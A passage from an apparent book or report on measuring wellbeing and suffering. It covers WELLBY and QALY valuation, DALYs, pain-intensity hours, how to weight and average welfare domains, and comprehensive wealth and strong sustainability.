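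The low value of a WELLBY comes from the QALY, a year of life in full health, which the Treasury already valued at £70,158 in 2019 terms. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8 on average. One small survey put the point at which life is no better than death at about 2. The Treasury thought this too high, because many more people report satisfaction of 2 or below than die by suicide, and assumed 1 instead. A QALY then equals 8 − 1 = 7 points for a year, so a WELLBY is worth £70,158 ÷ 7 = £10,023. The inference from suicide is weak, since people who see nothing good in their lives can have other reasons to go on living, such as their children. Using 2 instead of 1 would make a WELLBY worth about £11,700.

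The high value comes from evidence on income. The economist Daniel Fujiwara estimated that life satisfaction on a 1 to 7 scale rises by 1.25 times the natural logarithm of income. The Treasury multiplied this by 11/7, the ratio of the number of possible answers on the two scales, which gives 1.96:

life satisfaction = constant + 1.96 × ln(income)

On this formula, an extra pound adds (1.96 ÷ income) points. At average earnings of £30,673, one point therefore costs £30,673 ÷ 1.96 = £15,649. (Matching the endpoints of the two scales instead would mean multiplying by 10/6, giving about £14,700.) The central value of £13,000 is the midpoint between the two rounded figures, and no separate evidence supports it.

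Using average earnings for everyone prevents a rich person's satisfaction from counting for more than a poor person's. If the formula used each person's own earnings, a point of satisfaction would be worth about £5,100 for someone who earns £10,000 a year and £51,000 for someone who earns £100,000, because an extra pound matters less to the richer person. The richer person's satisfaction would then count ten times as much.

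It also makes the value of a change proportional to its size, whereas under the formula someone on average earnings would give up about £12,300 for a one-point gain but would need about £20,400 to make up for a one-point loss. HM Treasury suggests checking results against the formula when an effect exceeds about half a point. Many effects are smaller. Unemployment, for example, lowers life satisfaction by about 0.46 points in one British estimate, which comes to £5,980 a year on top of the lost wages.

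These values were still in place in mid-2026. In February the Treasury published a new edition of its main appraisal manual, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), which defines social value in terms of the benefits, costs and risks that affect people's wellbeing. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that when an MP asked in June whether the Treasury would update the wellbeing guidance, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pointed to the 2021 document and announced no revision. Officials therefore still start from £13,000 and adjust it for inflation and growth in income per head.

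### Whether one person's 7 equals another's

Adding up WELLBYs requires two assumptions, which the Treasury acknowledges. The first is that the steps on the scale are equal, so that going from 3 to 4 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8. The second is that a point is worth the same to everybody.

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed how much depends on the first assumption. Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while in another half answer 3 and half answer 8. The first town has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. But strictly speaking, the answers only put people in order. If happiness grows with the square of the number, so that steps near the top are larger, the averages become 36 and 36.5, and the second town is happier. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and could reverse the standard results in all of them,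 using transformations they considered plausible.

In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald compared people's ratings with their later actions, using surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia. The lower people rated their job, partner or home, the more likely they were to leave it, and the relationship was close to a straight line. If the step from 3 to 2 were a much bigger drop in feeling than the step from 8 to 7, it should produce a much bigger rise in resignations and divorces. The evidence is indirect, because unevenness in how people use the scale could cancel out unevenness in how feelings lead to action, but it would be a strange coincidence for this to happen with jobs, marriages and homes alike. The finding makes extreme distortions of the scale hard to believe, but mild ones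 remain possible and are enough to reverse close comparisons like the one between the two towns.

A straight line on average does not show that different people use the scale in the same way, or that each person's use of it stays the same over time. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025), Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik used old American surveys in which people rated both their present and their past lives. They concluded that people had reinterpreted the scale as conditions changed. After correcting for this, they found that Americans' well-being had increased substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, a period known for flat happiness scores. They suggest that such reinterpretation also explains why Ukrainians report about the same life satisfaction as before the war. However, their correction relies on memory, and people who like to think they have made progress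 may remember the past as worse than it was.

Differences in how people use rating scales matter more in some comparisons than in others. In a randomised trial, generous and harsh raters end up in both groups, so their differences mostly cancel out unless the treatment itself changes how people use the scale. Nothing balances raters in this way when countries are compared. The gap between Indonesia and Japan may partly reflect how people live and partly how modestly they describe their lives, and the averages don't show how much each contributes.

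### Adaptation

When someone's satisfaction score recovers after a misfortune, they may really feel better, they may have stopped hoping for what they lost, or they may be rescaling (using the survey's scale differently). Only feeling better is clearly good news, but all three can produce the same score.

People adapt to some things much more than to others. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2008) followed British people who became disabled and estimated that they regained roughly half of their lost life satisfaction after a moderate disability and about 30 per cent after a severe one. HM Treasury reports no adaptation to unemployment, and permanent effects from mental health conditions. A government that relied on WELLBYs alone would therefore spend more on jobs and mental health, and less on preventing disabilities that people get used to.

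Whether reported happiness captures how well someone's life is going depends partly on the theory of welfare. In a 2008 paper on adaptation and public policy, George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel discuss patients with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen that drains the bowel into a bag. These patients report being about as happy as other people, yet say they would give up around 15 per cent of their remaining lives to regain normal bowels. A hedonist can conclude that they overestimate how much better they would feel. On a desire theory, their willingness to give up years of life is strong evidence that the condition is bad for them, whatever their mood.

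Counts of deprivations avoid the problem, because a dirt floor is still a deprivation after twenty years. But they also miss real recovery, since a disabled woman who has rebuilt her life would have the same count as one who has not. It makes sense to collect both deprivation counts and reports of satisfaction, and to investigate where they differ. High satisfaction among people who lack food or cannot leave home should not be a reason to withdraw help.

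### Weighting and averaging the domains

Combining several indicators into one measure also requires weights. A dashboard, the format of the United Nations' work on alternatives to GDP, avoids this by reporting the indicators separately, but anyone who has to choose between two projects will still weigh the indicators somehow.

Equal weights are the most common choice, but they are less neutral than they look, because each area's share depends on how the list is divided. VanderWeele's index weights its twelve questions equally, which gives the two on finances one sixth of the total, though nobody has shown that one sixth is better than one twentieth. Without the financial questions, Mexico comes second in the first wave with 8.19 and Israel fourth with 8.00. Including them makes the two countries swap places. The published averages imply financial scores of about 4.9 for Mexico and 7.2 for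 Israel, so Mexico stays ahead of Israel only if finances get less than about 7.5 per cent of the weight.

Experts can set the weights instead, which at least makes someone responsible for them. Experts may know that untreated anaemia does more harm than most people realise, but they have no special knowledge of how much friendship is worth compared with health. Their weights can also be as elitist as any objective list.

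Another way to set the weights is to ask the people concerned. In some surveys, respondents choose between imaginary lives, such as one with slightly better health and one with slightly closer friends, and researchers infer the weights from their choices. The Global Flourishing Study has also asked participants how much they value various domains, so researchers could in principle weight each country's index by its own residents' priorities. That would respect cultural differences but make national scores harder to compare. Adaptation is a problem here too, because people who have never had much freedom may give it little weight.

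Finally, researchers can derive weights from the data. One technique gives the most weight to items that vary together, but this is a poor guide to importance. If everyone in a country were equally hungry, food would get no weight. Another technique weights each domain by how strongly it predicts life satisfaction. The resulting weights look sensible, but this approach assumes that life satisfaction is the right measure of welfare. If it is, the other questions are useful mainly for explaining life satisfaction.

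Even with the weights settled, there is more than one way to take an average. Suppose one person scores 9 for health, 9 for purpose and 1 for relationships, while another scores 6 for each:

- Arithmetic mean: (9 + 9 + 1) ÷ 3 = 6.3, against 6
- Geometric mean: ∛(9 × 9 × 1) = 4.3, against 6

The first person scores higher on the arithmetic mean, but the second scores higher on the geometric mean. A one-point gain in any area raises the arithmetic mean by the same amount, so good health can fully make up for loneliness. The geometric mean rises most when a person improves in the area where they are doing worst. Raising the first person's relationships score from 1 to 2 increases their geometric mean by 1.1, while raising their health score from 9 to 10 adds less than 0.2. The United Nations Development Programme switched its Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010 partly for this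 reason.

The geometric mean is the more plausible of the two if a good life needs some of everything, but it depends heavily on where the scale starts. A single score of 0 makes the whole result 0, however high the others are. A person who scores 9, 9 and 2.5 has a geometric mean of 5.9, just below the 6 of someone who scores three 6s. If the questionnaire had numbered the same answers from 1 to 11, the first person would score 10, 10 and 3.5 and rank higher, with a mean of 7.05 against 7. Renumbering doesn't change the ranking under the arithmetic mean. Anyone who uses the geometric mean therefore has to defend the claim that 0 on each question marks a real absence of the good it measures, which is difficult for questions such as how well someone understands their purpose.

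## Measuring suffering

A person can score low on measures of flourishing because she is bored, lonely or lacks purpose, without being in distress, and someone who scores well can still suffer terribly. For example, a man might spend 50 hours a year with cluster headaches, which are among the most painful conditions in medicine. If his mood is 0 out of 10 during attacks and 7 the rest of the time, his average over the year's 8,760 hours is 6.96. Asking him about his life as a whole would probably not reveal the attacks, and asking him about yesterday would reveal one only if it had happened that day.

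Surveys also miss many of the people who suffer most. People who are delirious or dying rarely fill in questionnaires, and researchers often leave out the places where they live. When Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, asked English adults to judge states of ill health, they sampled private homes, not care homes or prisons. Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018), in *People in states worse than dead*, posted questionnaires to 10,000 Swedes aged 65 and over. Response rates fell with age, although very poor health was most common among the oldest.

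### QALYs and states worse than death

Health economists have the most developed method for combining how bad a condition is with how long it lasts. They calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) by giving each state of health a weight and multiplying it by the time a person spends in that state. A weight of 1 means full health, and 0 means a state as bad as being dead. Ten years at 0.6 make 6 QALYs, and a treatment that raised the weight to 0.7 for those ten years would add 1 QALY.

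The weights usually come from a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version has five possible answers to each question, from no problems to extreme ones, and so describes 3,125 states. Interviewers ask members of the public to value a sample of these states by "time trade-off", and a statistical model fills in the rest. Devlin and colleagues used this procedure:

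1. The respondent imagines living for ten years in a given state and then dying.
2. The interviewer offers a shorter life in full health and varies its length until the two lives seem about equally good.
3. If the shorter life lasts *t* years, the state's value is *t* ÷ 10. Someone who thinks five healthy years as good as ten in the state gives it 0.5.
4. Some respondents would rather have no more life at all than ten years in the state. For them the interviewer puts ten healthy years in front of the ten bad ones and again looks for an equally good life in full health. The value is now (*t* − 10) ÷ 10. A respondent who would settle for five healthy years gives up five good years to avoid the bad ones, so the state gets −0.5.

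The lowest value the task allows is −1. A respondent who would rather die today than live ten healthy years followed by ten years in the health state gives that state −1, no matter how much worse she thinks it is.

Small changes in method shift these values considerably. The British values from the 1990s put about a third of the states in an older, shorter questionnaire below zero, with the worst at −0.594. Devlin and colleagues put only 5.1 per cent below zero, with the worst at −0.285. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, rejected their values over concerns about the data and the modelling. Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan then led a new study with 1,200 interviews across the United Kingdom, reported in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026). ISPOR's summary, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, gives −0.567 for the worst state. NICE confirmed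 on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new values, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* from ABPI, the drug industry's trade association.

The new UK values for EQ-5D-5L health states reduce the measured benefit of relieving some kinds of suffering. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) recalculates 39 past decisions and finds that the cost per QALY of cancer medicines falls by a median of 12 per cent. For medicines that treat other conditions without lengthening life, such as those for migraine, ulcerative colitis and eczema, it rises by a median of 59 per cent, which means about 37 per cent fewer QALYs at the same price. The Office of Health Economics' *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* explains that the new values for mild and moderate states are higher and closer together, even though pain and discomfort still weigh more than any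 other dimension. Because living with an illness now counts as less bad, relieving it yields fewer QALYs and surviving with it yields more, although patients' symptoms have not changed.

QALYs are also poorly suited to measuring short periods of agony. On the new values, an hour in the worst state counts as a loss of 1.567 hours of full health, or about 0.00018 QALYs. At £70,158 per QALY, the figure from which the Treasury priced the WELLBY, preventing that hour is worth about £12.50. Most people with a kidney stone would pay more than that to avoid an hour of pain. The value is low partly because it comes from a question about ten years, which is weak evidence of how bad an hour can be, and partly because the scale limits how bad a state can be rated.

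Another problem is that most people who value these states have never been in them. Bernfort and colleagues found 115 Swedes whose answers put them in a state "worse than dead" on the older British values. About 45 per cent of them said they were happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15 per cent were very dissatisfied with their lives. Some had probably adapted, as the patients with locked-in syndrome had. Defenders of public valuation reply that taxpayers fund the health service and should set its priorities. That may be a good reason to let the public decide how much relief is worth, but paying taxes doesn't give people special knowledge of what a condition feels like.

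### DALYs

Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) measure lost health, so a higher number is worse. To calculate them, researchers multiply the years people live with an illness by a "disability weight" from 0 (full health) to 1 (as great a loss as death), then add the years people lose by dying early. The Global Burden of Disease study uses DALYs to compare causes of ill health. Its latest edition, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), covers 204 countries and territories.

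Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, estimated disability weights by describing two imaginary people to respondents and asking which was healthier. They used a statistical model to estimate how far apart the two conditions were, with greater agreement among respondents implying a larger gap. They then placed the conditions on a scale from 0 to 1 using separate questions that compared programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness. The highest weights were 0.76 for acute schizophrenia and 0.71 for severe multiple sclerosis.

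The researchers asked about health rather than welfare because the same illness can do more damage to welfare in a country without health insurance. DALYs therefore leave out suffering that isn't ill health, such as grief or humiliation. They also cannot represent a state worse than death. Respondents in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* gave the terminal phase of cancer without medication a weight of only 0.588. If a woman spends her last three months in that condition, they count as 0.147 DALYs (0.588 × 0.25), the same as dying 54 days sooner. If the cancer also shortens her life by twenty years, those three months make up less than 1 per cent of her total DALYs.

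The weights depend heavily on wording. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added the psychological effects of isolation to the description of complete hearing loss, which raised its weight from 0.033 to 0.215. Mentioning incontinence raised the weight of a treated spinal injury below the neck from 0.047 to 0.296. But it made almost no difference whether respondents imagined a condition lasting for a week or for life. This gives some support to multiplying a fixed weight by time, though less than it seems to. Someone with a broken leg is healthier than someone with a broken back however long both last, and respondents did not have to consider whether a year of pain is 52 times as bad as a week of it.

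### Serious health-related suffering

The Lancet Commission on global access to palliative care and pain relief, an expert group convened by the medical journal, tried to count suffering more directly. It calls suffering health-related if it comes with illness or injury, and serious if it cannot be relieved without medical care and interferes with a person's physical, social or emotional functioning. To estimate the total, researchers list conditions that often cause this suffering, such as cancer and dementia. For each condition, they estimate what share of the people who die of it or live with it have symptoms such as pain, breathlessness or anxiety, then multiply those shares by the numbers of deaths and patients.

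The Commission designed the measure to show how many people need palliative care. *The evolution of serious health-related suffering from 1990 to 2021* (Knaul, Arreola-Ornelas et al., 2025) traces that need over three decades. The commentary *Towards opioid access without excess* estimates that over 50 million people in low- and middle-income countries have serious health-related suffering. *The burden of serious health-related suffering among cancer decedents* projects that by 2060, 16.3 million people a year will die of cancer with such suffering, and finds that the need is rising fastest in low-income countries.

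These figures show a burden that DALYs nearly hide, because they count the woman dying of cancer as one whole person in need. But a count of people does not distinguish a week of nausea from a month of agony. Researchers also estimate need from deaths and diagnoses, so the count would not fall if a country gave morphine to every dying patient, unless they revised the shares. A health ministry that wants to know whether it is relieving pain has to ask patients or their caregivers.

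### Hours of pain at four intensities

The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group that mainly studies farmed animals, records intensity and duration separately. It uses "pain" for physical and psychological suffering alike. Welfare Footprint Project's *Pain Intensity Categories*, published under the group's earlier name, distinguishes four levels by their effect on behaviour:

- **Annoying** pain is a discomfort and no more.
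- **Hurtful** pain clouds attention but leaves basic tasks possible.
- **Disabling** pain takes priority over most other behaviour.
- **Excruciating** pain is unbearable even for a few seconds. Signs include screaming, violent shaking and running into danger to escape.

Researchers divide an injury or other harm into phases, such as the first two days after a fracture and the weeks of healing. For each phase, they estimate how long it lasts and use behaviour, physiology and anatomy to estimate how likely the pain is to be at each level of intensity. If they judge that a hen's pain during the first 48 hours has a 60 per cent chance of being Disabling and a 40 per cent chance of being Hurtful, they record 28.8 Disabling hours and 19.2 Hurtful hours. If a quarter of the flock has the fracture, the average per hen is 7.2 Disabling hours and 4.8 Hurtful hours. They then add up the hours at each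 level across all phases and harms.

Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton, who work on the method, compare two problems of fast-growing chickens bred for meat. One is lameness. The other is electrical stunning before slaughter, when the slaughterhouse chooses settings that spoil less meat but make fewer birds unconscious. For the average bird they estimate:

| | Hurtful | Disabling | Excruciating |
|---|---|---|---|
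| Stunning at low-damage settings | 68 seconds | 156 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Lameness | 805,464 seconds (224 hours) | 193,068 seconds (54 hours) | 0 |

Stunning is the greater harm only if a second of Excruciating pain is at least 2,800 times as bad as a second of Disabling pain, assuming Hurtful pain has no weight. If Hurtful pain has the same weight as Disabling pain, the ratio must exceed 14,000.

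The seconds are midpoints of uncertain ranges, so they look more precise than they are. They also leave out secondary effects of lameness, such as infection, dehydration and lost sleep, which would make lameness worse. The comparison can hold even if the time at slaughter is badly wrong. If the true figure for Excruciating pain were ten times as high, the necessary ratio would still be about 280. The comparison is much more sensitive to the zero in the last column. If one in a thousand of the lame birds' Disabling seconds were really Excruciating, lameness would cause 193 seconds of Excruciating pain, more than twice as much as stunning. Even someone who gives extreme suffering absolute priority would then reduce lameness first.

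### How many mild hours equal an extreme one

The institute usually reports the four totals without combining them. That is often enough to choose between options, because one is better at every level. When none is, somebody has to decide how much worse an hour of extreme suffering is than an hour of mild suffering.

A hospital might have to choose between funding a cream that would spare some patients 10,000 hours of mild pain and a nerve block that would spare others 200 hours of extreme pain. If an hour of extreme pain is as bad as *w* hours of mild pain, the nerve block prevents as much suffering as 200 × *w* hours of mild pain. It therefore does more good than the cream only if *w* is above 50.

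Schuck-Paim and colleagues review evidence that the worst pain on a 0-to-10 scale is more than ten times as bad as the mildest. Women in labour, or just after it, preferred two hours of pain at level 5 to one hour at level 10, and 18 hours at level 1 to two hours at level 9. Level 9 was therefore more than nine times as bad as level 1 for them, although the study doesn't show how much more. Patients with back pain were willing to give up about 12 times as many years of life to escape severe pain as to escape mild pain. In a study of pain after surgery and from cancer, distress rose roughly with the cube of the pain category for surgical patients and a little faster than the square for cancer patients. The top of the scale would therefore be about 496 times as distressing as the bottom for surgical patients, and about 94 times for cancer patients.

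There is also an evolutionary reason to expect pain that signals a threat to life to be overwhelmingly unpleasant: it has to override everything else an animal is doing. This explains why intense pain takes priority while it lasts, but not how many months of milder pain would be equally bad.

A reader commenting on the essay *Short agony or long ache* objected that the steps between pain ratings may be unequal, a problem that also affects happiness scales. The surgical and cancer patients chose among words such as "weak", "severe" and "excruciating". Researchers gave those words evenly spaced numbers, and the steep curve may only reflect that spacing. The authors largely agreed with this criticism.

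Another comment pointed out that the lowest category in that study was "none". Starting from "weak" instead reduces the ratio to about 19 for surgical patients and 8 for cancer patients. Laboratory experiments have produced ratios of more than 3,000 for electric shocks and up to 25,000 for heat, but they have a similar weakness. Their baseline is a barely noticeable sensation, and almost any real pain will be thousands of times as intense as that.

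The way people are asked about pain also affects their answers. In one study of chronic pain, severe pain came out 6.5 times as bad as mild pain when people answered on paper, but only 1.7 times as bad in face-to-face interviews. People also remember a painful procedure as less bad if it ends with an extra period of milder pain, even though the pain lasts longer. In the discussion of their essay, the authors conceded that they knew of no good or recent studies of the question.

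For the hospital, the available ratios point in both directions:

| Evidence | Worst pain compared with mild | 200 extreme hours equal | Greater harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer pain, from "weak" | 8 | 1,600 mild hours | Mild pain |
| Back pain | 12 | 2,400 mild hours | Mild pain |
| Surgical pain, from "weak" | 19 | 3,800 mild hours | Mild pain |
| Cancer pain, whole scale | 94 | 18,800 mild hours | Extreme pain |
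| Surgical pain, whole scale | 496 | 99,200 mild hours | Extreme pain |

QALYs also imply an answer. On Devlin and colleagues' values, the mildest problems lower the weight by 0.05 and the worst state lowers it by 1.285, about 26 times as much. An economist who used that ratio would choose the cream, perhaps without noticing that the choice depended on the ratio.

The whole-scale ratios are too high for this purpose because they start from no pain. The others are probably too low, because few of the patients can have been in pain they could not have borne for another few seconds. If "extreme" means pain that severe, a ratio above 50 seems more likely than one below it, and the hospital should lean towards the nerve block. It should first check whether the mild pain causes further harm, such as depression or greater sensitivity to later pain, and add those hours to the total. Schuck-Paim and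 colleagues recommend first counting all the effects, then finding the ratio at which the decision would change, and then asking whether anyone can defend a ratio on the other side of it.

### Suffering without self-report

Babies cannot rate their pain, and this has led adults to underestimate it. Into the 1980s, surgeons operated on many newborns with little or no anaesthesia, partly because they doubted that newborns could feel pain as older patients do. Clinicians now use scales that score facial expression, muscle tension, posture and similar signs, and veterinary researchers use similar scales for animals. These scales can help a nurse decide whether a baby needs more pain relief, but they don't show how many minutes of mild pain are as bad as a minute of severe pain.

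No single sign proves that an animal or a baby is suffering, since a reflex can pull a limb away from heat without any feeling. The evidence is stronger when several kinds agree. *Stunning methods in aquaculture slaughter and their implications for fish welfare* reviews what happens when fish are taken out of water while conscious. Most species struggle, try to escape, and later avoid places where this has happened, which a simple reflex would not explain. In gilthead seabream, even brief exposure to air produces brain changes that researchers associate with negative emotion. Rainbow trout that have exercised to exhaustion often die after a minute in air, but this is weaker evidence because lack of oxygen would also kill an unconscious fish. A Welfare Footprint analysis of seven lines of evidence concluded that the experience is probably Disabling or Excruciating.

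That is a reasonable conclusion about fish, though it is less certain that a fish's Disabling pain feels like a human's. The institute assumes for now that an hour at a given level is equally bad in any species that can experience it. Species may differ in how intensely they feel pain and in how long an hour seems to them, and nobody has a way to measure either. (Whether equal pain in a fish should count equally is a separate, moral question.)

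The absence of signs is weak evidence against pain. A paralysed patient cannot grimace, a very weak baby may not cry, and many animals hide injuries that would attract predators. According to the institute's definitions, only Excruciating pain is impossible to conceal. When the signs are ambiguous and pain relief is cheap and safe, it makes sense to give it without waiting for proof. If the signs then disappear, and the drug has not just sedated the patient, their disappearance is further evidence of pain.

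### What to keep out of the score

A combined total should never replace the record of the worst experiences. Schuck-Paim and colleagues show why with an imaginary animal that spends ten minutes at each of the four levels of pain. Depending on the weights, its suffering equals anywhere from 1.8 to 167 hours of Disabling pain, and the ten Excruciating minutes account for over 90 per cent of the total at both ends of that range. The description "ten minutes of unbearable pain" is easier to understand than either total and doesn't change when somebody revises the weights.

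Doctors should not use a score to overrule a patient who asks for relief. An average weight for her condition may help a hospital plan its budget, but it gives a doctor no reason to disbelieve her when she says her pain is worse than average.

The most dangerous misuse of a negative value would be to treat it as a judgement on somebody's life. The value of −0.567 summarises how strangers feel about a state they imagine. It cannot show that a particular person in that state would be better off dead, and many of the Swedes in such states said they were happy.

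## Identifying and measuring enabling conditions

Surveys of flourishing and counts of suffering can both look good while an enabling condition is failing. In the town with the old wells, residents would keep rating their lives at 7 or 8 until salt water reached their taps, and by then the aquifer would be permanently ruined. Somebody therefore has to monitor the aquifer itself, after first explaining why it counts as an enabling condition and the town's bowling alley does not.

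### Three tests

A strict enabling condition passes three tests:

1. **Dependence.** Many lives would go much worse without it.
2. **No substitute.** Nothing else could do the same job at a bearable cost.
3. **Irreversibility.** Once it has gone, people could not restore it for generations, if ever.

All three are matters of degree, and the answers change with scale. A farmer can lose one pond without much harm, but losing all its ponds and lakes would badly harm a country.

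A stable climate does well on all three. Farmers choose crops, and people choose where to build cities, on the assumption that heat and rain will stay within a familiar range. Air conditioning and sea walls make up for some of the damage, mainly for people who can afford them. Recovery is also slow. In *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance*, Fanning and Raworth (2025) doubt that carbon dioxide can physically be brought back to a safe concentration by 2050, because the Earth takes so long to respond.

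Public trust, meaning people's confidence that strangers, courts and officials will mostly keep their word, easily passes the dependence test. Its substitutes, such as writing longer contracts, hiring more guards and employing relatives, are expensive and work badly. A society can rebuild trust, but this usually takes far longer than destroying it. Only deserved trust is worth preserving, however, since customers who trust a crooked bank would be better off not trusting it.

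A single industry usually doesn't count as an enabling condition, because it has substitutes. A town may depend on its steelworks so heavily that closure ruins it, but steel can come from elsewhere, and the workers can earn a living in other ways if they get enough help. The enabling condition is that people can earn a living. Owners and unions have an interest in claiming that everyone's welfare depends on their industry, and asking about substitutes is the best defence against such claims. An industry can qualify temporarily if, for example, it runs the only factory that makes a vital medicine.

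Human survival meets the criteria for an enabling condition more completely than anything else, at least for future human lives, because nothing could replace it for them and no one would be left to reverse its loss. It raises other difficulties, which come at the end of this section.

### Keeping total wealth from falling

The economist Robert Solow thought that very few things pass the test of having no substitute. *Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability* (Solow, 1992) argues that each generation must conserve "a generalized capacity to produce economic well-being". A generation may use up oil or copper if it leaves something equally useful in their place. Solow made an exception for a few unique things, such as Yosemite and the Lincoln Memorial, which people want to keep for their own sake.

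Solow acknowledged that this assumes people can always replace an exhaustible resource with more labour, machinery and renewable resources, though at a rising cost. If they could not, the economy would be like a watch that can be wound only once, and the only choice would be between "a short happy life and a longer unhappy one".

The Canadian economist John Hartwick worked out how much a country must invest to make up for the natural resources it uses up. For each barrel of oil, the amount is the price minus the cost of extracting the last barrel. Suppose a country sells a million barrels at £60 each, and the last barrel costs £35 to extract while the average barrel costs £20. The country must invest £25 a barrel, or £25 million, rather than the £40 million that the oil company earns over its costs. If it invests the amount calculated this way every year in assets such as schools and machines,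 and Solow's assumption about substitution holds, consumption need never fall.

This position, known as weak sustainability, requires that the total value of what people inherit not fall, whatever it consists of. Strong sustainability also requires that natural assets, or at least the most important of them, not decline, however much else people build.

Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, extended the idea from minerals to every kind of asset. In *The Welfare Economic Theory of Green National Accounts* (2008), he objects that gross national product takes no account of assets wearing out. The Human Development Index has the same defect. A country's output can grow for years while the soils, forests and fisheries it depends on shrink, and people who watch only output will not anticipate its fall.

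Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues (2012), in *Sustainability and the measurement of wealth*, set out the alternative in four steps. The first is to define welfare over time, V, as the sum of society's welfare U at every moment from today (t) onwards, with later welfare discounted at a rate δ:

V(t) = ∫ U(s) × e^(−δ(s − t)) ds

The second is to give each asset K a shadow price p, which is the amount that one more unit of it would add to V:

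p = ∂V/∂K

A shadow price can differ a great deal from a market price. A new trawler costs money, but its shadow price can be negative where anyone may fish and too many already do, because one more trawler may reduce everybody's catch for years. A wetland's shadow price includes the value of what it helps to produce, such as fish, and the pleasure people take in having it there.

The third step is to add up comprehensive wealth:

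W = p₁K₁ + p₂K₂ + … + r × t

The last term treats time as if it were an asset with its own price, r. It covers whatever changes for reasons outside the model, such as new technology or a coup. The final step is to check that wealth is not falling when prices stay fixed:

r + p₁ × (yearly change in K₁) + p₂ × (yearly change in K₂) + … ≥ 0

Suppose a country with £200 billion of wealth adds £6 billion of buildings and machines in a year and £3 billion of education, loses £7 billion of forest and soil, and gains £1 billion from better technology. Its wealth has risen by £3 billion. But if its population grew by 2 per cent, wealth per head has fallen, because wealth would have had to rise by £4 billion to keep pace with population. For this reason, Dasgupta (2010), in *Nature’s role in sustaining economic development*, uses wealth per head as the criterion.

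### When rising wealth means lasting welfare

Arrow and colleagues prove that a small change increases welfare over time if and only if it increases comprehensive wealth at fixed shadow prices. The result follows from the definitions, so it holds whatever the facts are. Whether a published wealth figure predicts anything depends on four further conditions.

The list of assets has to be complete. Arrow and colleagues applied their method to five countries between 1995 and 2000. In China and India, new buildings and machines alone made up for the loss of natural capital per head. In the United States and Brazil, it also took growth in education and knowledge. Venezuela made up for its loss only when the researchers counted improvements in health. They valued health at more than twice all the other assets combined, so it largely determined how fast each country's wealth grew. A country could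 therefore lose much of its forest and still show clear growth in wealth per head because its people were living longer.

Shadow prices also have to reflect the future, because they depend on what people will be short of in fifty years and what they will be able to use instead. *The fault is not in economics* (Mereconomics, 2021), a review of Dasgupta's work, explains that adding up assets does not treat them all as interchangeable, although critics often say it does. An asset with no substitute would have an extremely high shadow price, so losing it would outweigh any gain elsewhere. In theory, the method therefore protects an irreplaceable aquifer, but somebody has to estimate the price, often from market data, and markets are bad at pricing things that nobody owns.

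Fixed prices are a fair guide to small changes, such as the loss of one more hectare of forest, but not to the loss of the whole forest. Dasgupta stresses that natural processes are rarely linear. A lake, for example, can absorb fertiliser for decades with little visible effect and then turn green within a few summers.

Finally, passing the test in one year does not guarantee that welfare will never fall. The test amounts to checking that welfare today is no higher than a weighted average of all welfare from now on. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, welfare after the first hundred years gets about 5 per cent of the weight. A society whose welfare is 7 today, 7.5 for the next century and 0 forever after that would pass, because its weighted average is 7.1.

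### Setting a minimum

Supporters of strong sustainability doubt that anyone can estimate the prices well enough or that nature is as replaceable as Solow assumed. The economist Herman Daly points out that boats and fish are complements, so a fishing fleet is worthless without fish. If ten boats can land 1,000 tonnes a year but the sea can yield only 400, an eleventh boat adds nothing. Daly also argues that a generation can pass on only the means to welfare, not welfare itself, because its descendants may use what they inherit in ways that make them miserable. He concludes that each generation should keep natural capital above a minimum level.

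The natural assets that pass all three tests are called critical natural capital. For these, the simplest rule is to find the level below which the asset stops functioning and stay above it. A more flexible version is the safe minimum standard, which the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed in 1952. It requires keeping enough of a species or resource for it to survive, unless the cost is unreasonably high. Defenders of a project must therefore show that preservation costs too much, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit analysis has no presumption in favor of preservation.

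The two approaches can disagree. Suppose a developer wants to build on 100 hectares of a 250-hectare wetland. The buildings would be worth £80 million after subtracting the resources used to build them, and appraisers value the lost wetland at £50 million. Wealth would rise by £30 million, so the project passes on this measure.

It would fail if the wetland were worth more than £80 million, which is 1.6 times the appraisers' estimate of £50 million. Appraisers could easily undervalue a wetland by that much if they counted the fish and the flood protection but forgot that the reeds clean the town's water.

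Now suppose ecologists estimate that the wetland needs 180 hectares to keep the water clean. The project would leave 150, so it fails the threshold test however valuable the buildings are. If the wetland had originally covered 300 hectares, 200 would remain and the project would pass both tests.

If the town could build and run a treatment plant for £20 million, the plant could replace the wetland in cleaning the water, and the minimum would no longer decide the choice by itself. The project would still add £10 million (80 − 50 − 20), provided that the £50 million did not already include the value of clean water. If the plant cost £35 million, the project would lose £5 million.

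Small projects are harder to judge one at a time. If ten developers each take 10 hectares, each can show a gain of £8 million against a loss of £5 million. The first seven leave exactly 180 hectares, and the eighth spoils the water. An appraiser who recalculated the shadow price before each sale would see it jump before the eighth, but most appraisers would keep using £500,000 a hectare because it was the figure in last year's report.

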